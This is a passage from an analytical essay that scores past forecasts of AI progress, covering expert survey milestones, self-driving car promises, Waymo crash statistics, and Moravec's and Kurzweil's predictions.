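Laundry comes first in the combined estimates, as the expected order suggests. Python code, LEGO and the school essay follow within a year and a half of one another, but so few people judged each task that the order of these three means little. In the middle column, the essay comes well before both Python and LEGO. The researchers gave similar dates to several other language tasks, including amateur-standard translation (8 years), telephone banking (8.2) and transcribing speech in a noisy room (7.8). They expected the earliest successes in games, with Angry Birds at 3 years and the World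 Series of Poker at 3.6.

The large gap in the forecasts is between the robot race and the bestseller. The researchers expected machines to manage short tasks, both physical and verbal, within about a decade, but to need until the middle of the century to write a popular novel or do serious mathematics. This differs from the expectation that robots would come first and language last, though both put the most admired intellectual work at the end.

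The researchers' forecasts for whole jobs were similar. They put even odds on machines outperforming truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. They expected their own job, AI researcher, to last far longer. The estimate was 80 years among those who took their first degree in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America.

The researchers dated the school essay to 2026 and truck driving, the job most people expected to be automated next, to 2027. This weakens the claim that experts uniformly expected the reverse of what happened. The comparison is imperfect, because AI Impacts asked about jobs in a separate set of questions, and a job is harder to automate than a single task that sounds like it. The researchers also gave much later dates when thinking about jobs. They gave even odds of automating every occupation within 122 years, but of automating every task within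 45, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. If the list of milestones had included "drive a truck on a motorway", they might well have dated it before the essay.

### Levermore's score after six and a half years

In March 2023, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to build the system, Levermore compared what had publicly happened by February 2023 with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. Levermore judged that ten milestones had been reached, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the true number. The researchers had expected about nine, so their forecasts matched the overall pace well.

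The forecasts were less accurate about which milestones would arrive. Levermore measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event happens, a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a 10% forecast scores 0.81. The researchers scored 0.21, where 0 is perfect and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

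Levermore used only the answers from researchers who were asked how many years it would be until AI had a given chance of doing each task, so the medians in the scoring differ from the combined estimates in the 2017 paper. This was sensible in 2023, because the other researchers were asked for the probability within set periods, and even the shortest of these, ten years, had not yet ended. Levermore then rounded each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had been asked about. A task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% at five and a half years, although a smooth curve would have put it higher. As Levermore acknowledged, this makes the researchers look more cautious than they were.

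Seven milestones had a 50% forecast after rounding. The three that came true were grouping unfamiliar pictures, sorting long lists and answering simple factual questions. The four that failed were laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes, all of which involved a robot or a game. Six of the milestones with a 10% forecast came true, including writing Python code and two kinds of question answering. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in robotics and games.

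Levermore tested whether the researchers knew anything about the order by shuffling their forecasts among the milestones, so that the LEGO task, for example, might get the dates for poker. Shuffling preserves the overall level of optimism but removes any information about which tasks are easier. The score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about the order.

But Levermore shuffled only once, and the result of one shuffle depends heavily on luck. The rounded forecasts are 24 at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Assigning them at random to ten successes and 22 failures gives an average score of about 0.27, not 0.31. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. By this measure the researchers knew only a little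 about the order, though the rounding probably hides some of what they knew.

Because the set is so small, a few doubtful judgments also matter. Levermore marked the school essay as unmet, although ChatGPT had been available for almost three months, probably because Levermore counted only public successes and the milestone required high grades and a clean result from plagiarism detectors. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had already suggested that language models might be able to write such essays, but they knew of nobody who had tested it. The study in which teachers preferred ChatGPT's essays to those of secondary-school students appeared later in 2023. Marking the essay as met would have worsened the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, because they had given it only a 10% chance, after rounding.

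The Atari milestone is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the games, while Levermore counted it as unmet. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a second scoring of the survey, lists the laundry, race and LEGO milestones for robots as unmet, as Levermore does. It dates the Python code milestone to 2021, five years before the date it gives for the researchers' forecast.

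### Nine milestones after ten years

By December 2026, ten and a half years had passed since the survey, long enough to test several forecasts that Levermore had to leave open. The comparison below uses the combined estimates for the nine milestones in the table above. It counts years from the start of June 2016 and dates each success from the first convincing public result.

The laundry-folding milestone is still unmet. The French towel-folding machine that DeGeurin described was slower than a human worker in late 2026, and identical towels are easier to fold than the shirts and jumpers that a clothing store sells. The success rate that Sunday Robotics reported for its home robot doesn't measure speed.

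The **LEGO** milestone, building any set sold in shops from its printed instructions, has also not been met. In September 2025 the start-up Generalist AI showed robot arms copying small brick models that a person had just built, a much easier task.

**The 5 km race** milestone was much closer to being met than it looked in April 2025, when the fastest humanoid in a Beijing half-marathon took two hours and 40 minutes. In April 2026 a robot from the phone maker Honor ran the event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It averaged about 12 minutes per 5 km, which is faster than the human world record for a 5 km road race. The robot was fast enough to meet the milestone, but on a strict reading the milestone could remain open because the robot did not race the best human runners over 5 km.

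**Python code** dates from the middle of 2021, when OpenAI presented Codex, and **the school essay** from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

**The top-40 song** is harder to judge, because the wording requires only a song "good enough" to reach the chart. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, so this doesn't show that the song could have reached the main one. The milestone counts as open here.

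The **bestseller** milestone is also open. Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026, and a novel is much harder to write than a school essay.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 **Putnam** mathematics competition, above the best human entrant's score of 90.

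The **publishable theorems** milestone counts as met by August 2026, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by then. People had posed most of those questions, whereas the milestone requires the system to find its own theorems. A stricter reading would put the date somewhat later but would barely change the forecast's error of more than thirty years.

| Milestone | Expected after | Arrived after | Error |
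|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 5.6 years | more than 10.5 years | at least 4.9 years late |
| Python code | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 early |
| LEGO | 8.4 | more than 10.5 | at least 2.1 late |
| School essay | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 early |
| Top-40 song | 11.4 | more than 10.5 | at most 0.9 early |
| 5 km race | 11.8 | 9.9 | 1.9 early |
| Bestseller | 33 | more than 10.5 | at most 22.5 early |
| Putnam | 33.8 | 9.5 | 24.3 early |
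| Publishable theorems | 43.4 | 10.2 | 33.2 early |

If each milestone had arrived on its even-odds date, four of the nine would have arrived by June 2026, the ten-year mark. Of those four, Python code and the essay had arrived by then, but laundry and LEGO had not. Two milestones expected later, the race and the Putnam, had also arrived. The theorems followed that summer, making five of the nine by December.

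For the physical tasks, the average error is (4.9 + 2.1 − 1.9) ÷ 3 = 1.7 years late. This is a minimum, because the errors for laundry and LEGO grow until a robot succeeds. If the race is counted as still open, its error is at most 1.3 years early, and the minimum average rises only to 1.9 years late.

Python code and the essay were both 3.1 years early. Including the song and the bestseller raises the average to (3.1 + 3.1 + 0.9 + 22.5) ÷ 4 = 7.4 years early, but this is only an upper limit because the bestseller, which contributes about three-quarters of the total, could still arrive on time in 2049. The 3.1-year average is better evidence about language and code so far, although it leaves out the tasks on which machines have been slower.

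The mathematics milestones arrived an average of (24.3 + 33.2) ÷ 2 = 28.8 years earlier than forecast. Measuring the error in years exaggerates the contrast a little, because a forecast of 5.6 years cannot be 24 years too long. Ratios avoid this problem, and they also show that the researchers' largest error was in mathematics. They allowed about 1.5 times as long as the essay needed and 1.6 times as long as Python code needed, but 3.6 times as long for the Putnam and 4.3 times for the theorems. Laundry has already taken almost twice as long as they allowed.

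These are the dates when each task was achieved, but the researchers were predicting when it would become feasible, which could have been up to a year earlier. Subtracting a year from every date would reduce the delay for physical tasks to at least 0.7 years and make the other milestones earlier still. The forecasts for physical tasks were therefore not very far off as a group, and most of their error came from the laundry forecast.

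The predicted order can be scored by comparing the milestones two at a time and counting a pair as correct if the milestone that the researchers expected first also arrived first. Six of the 36 pairs consist of milestones that are both still open, which leaves 30. The researchers were right about 15 and wrong about 15, which is what guessing would achieve on average. If the race counts as still open, they were right about 13 and wrong about 13. Without the two mathematical milestones, they were right about nine pairs out of 15.

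That is a poor result, but the nine milestones are not a random sample of the 32. They include mathematics contests and mathematics research, where the errors were enormous, and leave out tasks such as poker, which arrived early, as the researchers expected. The researchers seem to have had some sense of what would be easy in the short run, but almost none of where mathematics belonged in the order.

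### How later surveys moved the dates

Zhang and colleagues asked 296 researchers about 18 of the same milestones. Most answered in the autumn of 2019, before GPT-3 was released. The researchers gave earlier dates than those in the 2016 survey for 13 of the 18. The forecast moved 24.7 years earlier for the bestseller, 29.3 years for the Putnam and 11.9 years for the theorems. These were large changes in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues suggested that new language models might explain the change for the bestseller.

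The two surveys are hard to compare, however. In 2019 respondents estimated when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", a harder standard than feasibility. The school essay had become a ten-page college essay, and the LEGO robot could now use specialised hardware. Zhang and colleagues also combined the answers differently, taking the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve instead of averaging the curves. Applying their method to the same 2016 answers moves the forecast for the bestseller from 2049 to 2059.

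The samples were small, too. In 2019, among the people asked to name a year, 19 judged laundry and 14 judged the song. From 2016 to 2019, the median forecast for laundry rose from 5.5 years to 10, while the median for the song fell from 10 years to 5.5. Statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the milestone forecasts as a whole had changed. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and found no clear change in their milestone forecasts.

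AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked almost the same questions as the 2016 survey. Its 738 respondents answered that summer, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Another survey, in October 2023, drew 2,778 researchers from a wider set of conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results. The expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in 2016, and those for the other three were earlier.

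Part of this apparent rise in pessimism during years of rapid progress was unavoidable, because someone answering in 2023 can't name a date before 2023. Laundry had been forecast for the start of 2022 and Angry Birds for 2019, so their dates could only move later. The surveys also kept tasks that AI could arguably do already. The changes in the job forecasts are more informative. Truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon all moved later than in 2016, while AI researcher moved earlier. By 2023, the estimate for truck drivers had moved from 2027 to around 2035.

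Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, with an average shift of one year earlier across all 32. Among respondents asked to name a year, the date for writing a bestseller moved about six years earlier, and the date for writing Python code about two and a half. The date for folding laundry moved less than a year earlier, and the date for assembling LEGO moved slightly later. The date for proving publishable theorems changed by no more than a tenth of a year. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that machines would soon write well, but it doesn't seem to have changed their forecasts for mathematics.

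By 2023 the researchers ranked Python code and the school essay first among all the tasks, which took little foresight because AI could already do both. They expected the other seven of the nine in this order: the song, laundry, the bestseller, LEGO, the Putnam, the robot race and the theorems. The last three on that list were the next three to arrive.

In answers to questions new to the 2023 survey, researchers still expected robots to do some skilled manual work before AI could do research mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same study, gives their forecasts as 17 years until a robot could wire a new house, 22 until AI could produce publishable theorems, and 27 until it could solve a long-unsolved problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In September 2026, less than three years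 after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an existing job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences, health care, management and the arts. No manual trade was among the five most common groups.

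## Self-driving cars: the capability expected first

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated by 2027. Several car companies were more optimistic, and had by then promised driverless vehicles for 2020 or 2021. No other physical skill attracted so many public promises with specific dates, so driving is a good case for studying how such forecasts go wrong.

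### From desert races to dated promises

As late as 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could hardly take over. In March of that year DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off, and the best got stuck after seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, DARPA held a third race on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey California traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed it.

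Google hired engineers from the leading teams and started its own project in 2009. In October 2010 it announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person behind the wheel ready to take over. Frey and Osborne, writing in 2013, and many people in industry and government thought the remaining step was short, which was reasonable after such rapid progress.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Result at the due date |
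|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | September 2017 | Missed; selected families near Phoenix were riding with a safety driver |
| Nissan, August 2013 | "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles" | 2020 | Missed, unless driver assistance counts |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Missed; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
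| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | Missed; Lyft had just sold its self-driving division |
| British government, November 2017 | "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021" | 2021 | Missed; Parliament passed the necessary law in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none |

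Brin came closest, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public three years after the date he gave. The British date was a target, not strictly a forecast.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Neither list is a random sample, because people tend to collect promises that failed. The speakers also had cars to sell or investors to attract, so they may not have given their honest best guesses.

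Even Waymo, which eventually succeeded, was far too optimistic. In March 2018, it said that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for Waymo's service in the first two years of production, or by about 2022. According to Brooks, Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025. It now plans to have 20,000 cars of all kinds by the end of 2027.

### What a good demonstration leaves out

Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death, and the 2007 race covered about 60 miles. A demonstration that short shows whether a car can cope with common situations, but most of the danger lies in uncommon ones. RAND, an American policy research institute, made a similar point in testimony about licensing. It said a road test could show that an autonomous vehicle had basic driving skills, but not that it was safe. An examiner can infer more from a short drive with a human learner, because the learner already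 has eyesight and common sense, which engineers can't take for granted in a car.

Brooks describes an uncommon situation from November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a pallet from a lorry on Brooks's steep San Francisco street, and the nine-foot load stuck out past the side of the vehicle. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk straight at it until it backed away, three times, before it turned round, probably with a remote worker's help. A human driver would have understood the situation at once. No engineer would have thought to test for that exact scene, and a great many scenes like it occur in a city.

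A single failure can also end a whole programme, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names two crashes that did. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. General Motors stopped the service within weeks and closed it for good in December 2024. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, yet few people propose ending human driving. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained of this double standard in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. I think his complaint is fair, but companies still have to plan for how little failure the public tolerates from driverless cars.

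Self-driving cars also faced more ordinary obstacles. Google's early cars carried a roof-mounted laser scanner that cost about $75,000. They also relied on detailed maps, which staff had to make for each new area and keep up to date. When a car has no driver, injured people will claim against the company that runs it, which gives the company a strong reason to wait. Companies also had to get permission state by state. Arizona required very little, while California required one permit to operate without a driver and another to charge passengers.

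By comparison, a program that drafts letters can save time even if most of its drafts are bad. Say a letter takes 30 minutes to write and a draft takes three minutes to read. If the program produces a usable draft with probability p, and the user writes the letter by hand whenever the draft is bad, the average time is 3 + 30(1 − p) minutes. That is less than 30 minutes whenever p is above 10%. A program that fails 70% of the time still saves six minutes per letter on average.

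Nobody can review a drive before it happens, so someone has to watch the road the whole time. That takes as long as driving, so a taxi company saves nothing on wages until the car is reliable enough to go unwatched, which is a very high threshold. A drafting tool, by contrast, becomes gradually more useful as it improves.

### How many miles would prove it safe?

In 2016, when many of the promises were new, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it had crossed that threshold. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

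If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, one needs a distance that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the distance is about 3 divided by the rate:

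n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

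The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption explicitly in a discussion among safety engineers quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. In practice, developers keep changing the software, so some of the early miles are evidence about an older version of the car.

It also takes far fewer miles to test for less severe outcomes. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone. They recommended simulation and pilot services as well, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

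Waymo's first million miles without anyone at the wheel were too few to show whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police, and the national average that Kalra and Paddock used implies 1.9 over the same distance. With so few collisions, the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human average to nearly four times that average.

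### Brooks's predictions and their scores

Some specialists doubted the companies' promises at the time. In 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said that estimates ranged from three years to thirty and that the truth was "a bit of both", because the cars would arrive first in places where driving was easy. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. Both were right, though neither gave a date specific enough to check.

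On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every January since. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, explains that he was responding to the hype of the time, including the belief that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of the predictions give a year before which something will not happen.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
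|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Roughly right; Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| The same in ten major cities, with cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Held; Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city without fixed stops, even in a limited area | 2032 | Years too late, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
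| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together | 2024 | Held; Brooks knew of no plans for one |

Predictions of this kind are easier to get right than they look, because "not before 2024" is wrong only if the event happens earlier. Someone who had written "not before 2100" beside every item would also have been right about most of them. The row dated 2032 is the most informative because the event happened before then.

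Brooks accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. But he doesn't count it as driverless, because the cars can call on remote staff, and he writes that people believe this happens every few miles. The Californian figures for the third quarter of 2026 show about four such calls per hundred rides, and his original prediction didn't mention remote help. It is fairer to mark the prediction as wrong by about eight years, a larger error than several of the companies made by expecting driverless cars too soon.

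Brooks was still a much better guide overall. His dates implied small, restricted services in the early 2020s and slow growth afterwards, which is what happened until about 2024. He attributes his record to treating research, publicity and deployment as separate processes that move at very different speeds. A good research result can produce publicity within months, but putting cars on the streets of fifty cities takes many years.

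Sceptics could also declare victory too soon. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* said doubters had been vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, but the order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept operating, and by autumn 2026 it served about 15 metropolitan areas, more than the ten cities Brooks had thought likely in January of that year.

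### What finally made driverless taxis work

Waymo succeeded at a smaller problem than the one in most of the promises. Brooks recalls that a "self-driving car" used to mean a private car that would take its owner anywhere. Waymo runs taxis, so it can choose the streets, maintain the maps and call the whole fleet back to its depots. In the industry's terms its cars are Level 4, which means that they need no human driver under certain conditions. Level 5 cars would need none under any conditions, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that they do not yet exist. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund.)

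The company also took on driving conditions roughly in order of difficulty. It started on the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix, moved into San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began carrying passengers on freeways only in late 2025. In January 2026, Brooks pointed out that the company had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, but it opened to the public in Denver that September.

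Better machine perception made this possible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began training large neural networks on graphics chips. Waymo used such networks to recognise other road users and predict their movements, and practised on billions of simulated miles. The teams in the desert races had neither these networks nor simulated practice on that scale.

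People still do part of the work. When the software can't interpret a scene, the car can stop and a remote worker can tell it what to do, which turns some dangerous mistakes into delays. The software therefore no longer has to handle every situation, as long as it can detect the ones it can't handle and the car has somewhere safe to wait. Other workers clean and charge the cars, and Brooks cites a report that Waymo pays people about $20 through an app for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

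This arrangement works badly when many cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. An earthquake could cause the same problem, and the stationary cars could then block fire engines.

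All this was expensive. Waymo raised $5.6 billion for its expansion in 2025, when its annual revenue was about $350 million. Brooks observes that every company that has run driverless taxis in the United States was backed by a very large corporation.

### How the cars compare with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues published the best independent comparison in July 2026. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 159, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles.

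The data for human drivers came from police records for the same urban areas and years. The comparison excluded freeways, which Waymo did not use at the time. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers, but that result was based on two crashes.

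The judgments about what people would report are subjective, though the researchers tried to err against Waymo. Nearly half the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and the researchers lacked the mileage figures to adjust for speed. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can be safer than average without being as safe as a careful person.

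Waymo's own latest comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Waymo figures come from federal crash reports, and the human ones come from police records. Waymo raises the human rate to account for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

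Those adjustments are reasonable, but they matter a lot. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area. As a rough check, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues, even though Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might not report. The cars are therefore very likely in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets they use, though the size of the advantage is less certain.

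Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but not without deaths. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving Waymos. Both crashes began when another vehicle hit a Waymo or the traffic around it from behind. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. These numbers are too small to show whether the cars reduce deaths, however strong the evidence on injuries is.

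### Late in capability or only in deployment?

Narayanan treats driving as a case of slow deployment. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he thinks there was little reason to doubt that the technology would eventually be viable. Governments therefore had plenty of time to prepare for its effects on drivers but mostly wasted it.

He is right about the warning time, but slow deployment explains only part of the delay. Arizona's government put few obstacles in Waymo's way and Google had plenty of money, so Waymo could have deployed its cars throughout Phoenix if they had been ready in 2015, when one carried a blind passenger alone through Austin. But according to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver in 2020. For most of those years, the cars weren't reliable enough to drive unsupervised, and because one bad error can kill someone,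 reliability is a large part of the ability to drive.

After 2023, deployment caused most of the delay. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. Waymo's total driverless mileage then grew 38-fold in 32 months, as the company built cars, mapped cities and obtained permits. In 2012, many people had in mind private cars that could drive anywhere in any weather, and the technology is still not capable of that.

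## Scenarios and foresight reports from 1966 to 2021

Unlike the car companies' promises about one product, scenarios and foresight reports described whole futures, so they show where driving came in relation to office work, writing and art. Nine of the better-known examples differ from one another more than the popular story of the reversal suggests, and three of them give no order.

The oldest of these reports, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), came from the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Congress set up the commission in 1964, when many people feared that computers and automatic machinery would cause permanent mass unemployment. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. The report concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work. It argued that total spending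 in the economy mainly determined how many people were unemployed, while technological change helped determine who they were. This argument did not require ranking what machines would learn to do first, and the report did not try to.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, published *Work/Technology 2050* in 2019. Its three scenarios describe a mixed outcome, a period of political and economic turmoil, and a world where most people work for themselves on things they care about. The scenarios differ mainly in how well governments and societies prepare. They do not set out the order in which machines take over driving, office work and art, so this report also cannot be scored on order.

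### Chores first and abstract thought last

Hans Moravec did predict an order in which capabilities would arrive, and it is a surprising one for the man who described Moravec's paradox. *Robot* (1999) predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. His December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* laid out the route in four generations of general-purpose robots.

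The first generation, due by 2010, would be as big as a person, have about as much computing power as a lizard's brain, and do almost any simple chore that somebody had programmed. The second, comparable to a mouse, would learn from success and failure. The third, comparable to a monkey, would rehearse its actions in a simulation of its surroundings, including the wishes of the people there. Only the fourth generation "will be able to abstract and generalize".

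The order followed from an estimate of how much computing each kind of brain does. Moravec began with the retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second. From his experience with robot vision, he knew that a computer needed at least 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 regions × 10 detections × 100 instructions = 1,000 million instructions per second

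Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing circuits would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so he scaled the estimate to 75 million MIPS and rounded it up to 100 million. A typical personal computer of 1999 fell short of that by a factor of about a million, or 20 doublings. Closing the gap would take 20 years if computing power doubled every year, as it did in the 1990s, and 40 years if it doubled every two. Moravec allowed 30 or 40 years. He expected a lizard-like robot decades earlier because it needed only 5,000 MIPS, a twenty-thousandth of the human figure.

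Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, pointed out that the first AI programs had reasoned almost as well as people, though only in very narrow areas. Their symbols meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A medical program, for example, needed someone to type in the patient's symptoms and someone to carry out the treatment. A third-generation robot's simulation would connect such symbols to physical things, and engineers could then add the reasoning programs. Moravec therefore expected general reasoning to arrive only after machines understood the physical world.

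Moravec was wrong about that last step, because language models learned to reason about a wide range of subjects, if unevenly, from text and without a robot's experience of the world. Growth in computing power didn't produce the order he expected either. Desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but no universal robot followed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia chips that could each perform up to 125 trillion simple operations a second, while Moravec thought a human brain required 100 trillion instructions a second. The comparison is rough because an operation on such a chip is not equivalent to one of his instructions. Still, GPT-3, trained on chips with roughly the computing power he expected of fourth-generation robots, could write essays before anyone had built a first-generation robot.

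Moravec wrote that if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill, this would count against his view, and scientists would have to look for a fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. Housework now looks like it could be such a skill, although the shortage of recorded hand movements may explain robots' slow progress equally well.

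Moravec was more accurate about the first mass-market robot, which he expected to be a small vacuum cleaner. Electrolux began selling one in 2001, and iRobot's much cheaper Roomba followed a year later. But he overestimated the computing required. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) described a vacuum cleaner with a 1,000 MIPS computer and a three-dimensional map of the home, while the first Roomba had 512 bytes of working memory and no map.

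Moravec thought that vacuum cleaners would lead to machines with arms for dusting and picking things up, and then to the universal robot. In the slides for a related talk, *Robots*, he expected the universal robot around 2020 instead of 2010, but it had not arrived by 2026.

His account of why earlier robots had failed commercially explains this delay better than his estimates of brainpower do. Factories had tried robots that navigated on their own, but rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Customers would forgive a failure only after about six months of trouble-free work. They also couldn't afford to call in a specialist each time a floor-cleaning route changed. Reliability and setup without a specialist are both much harder to achieve in millions of different homes than in one factory.

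Moravec also came close to describing the reversal. He opened the 2000 essay by supposing that computers would soon automatically meet most of people's information needs. That would leave people "a vaster number of essential physical tasks", such as building, repair, cleaning and transport. He meant this as a reason to build robots and predicted that they would come soon, but his opening describes 2026 more accurately than that prediction does.

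The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the same growth in computing power in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but arrived at a different order. He predicted that in 2009 cars would steer themselves on specially equipped highways, telephones would translate conversations, and musicians would routinely play alongside computer-generated partners. By 2019 he expected reliable household robots, computers that did most of the driving, and machine artists that people took seriously in all the arts. Kurzweil had written a program that composed poems, which may explain why he didn't think machine art was far off.

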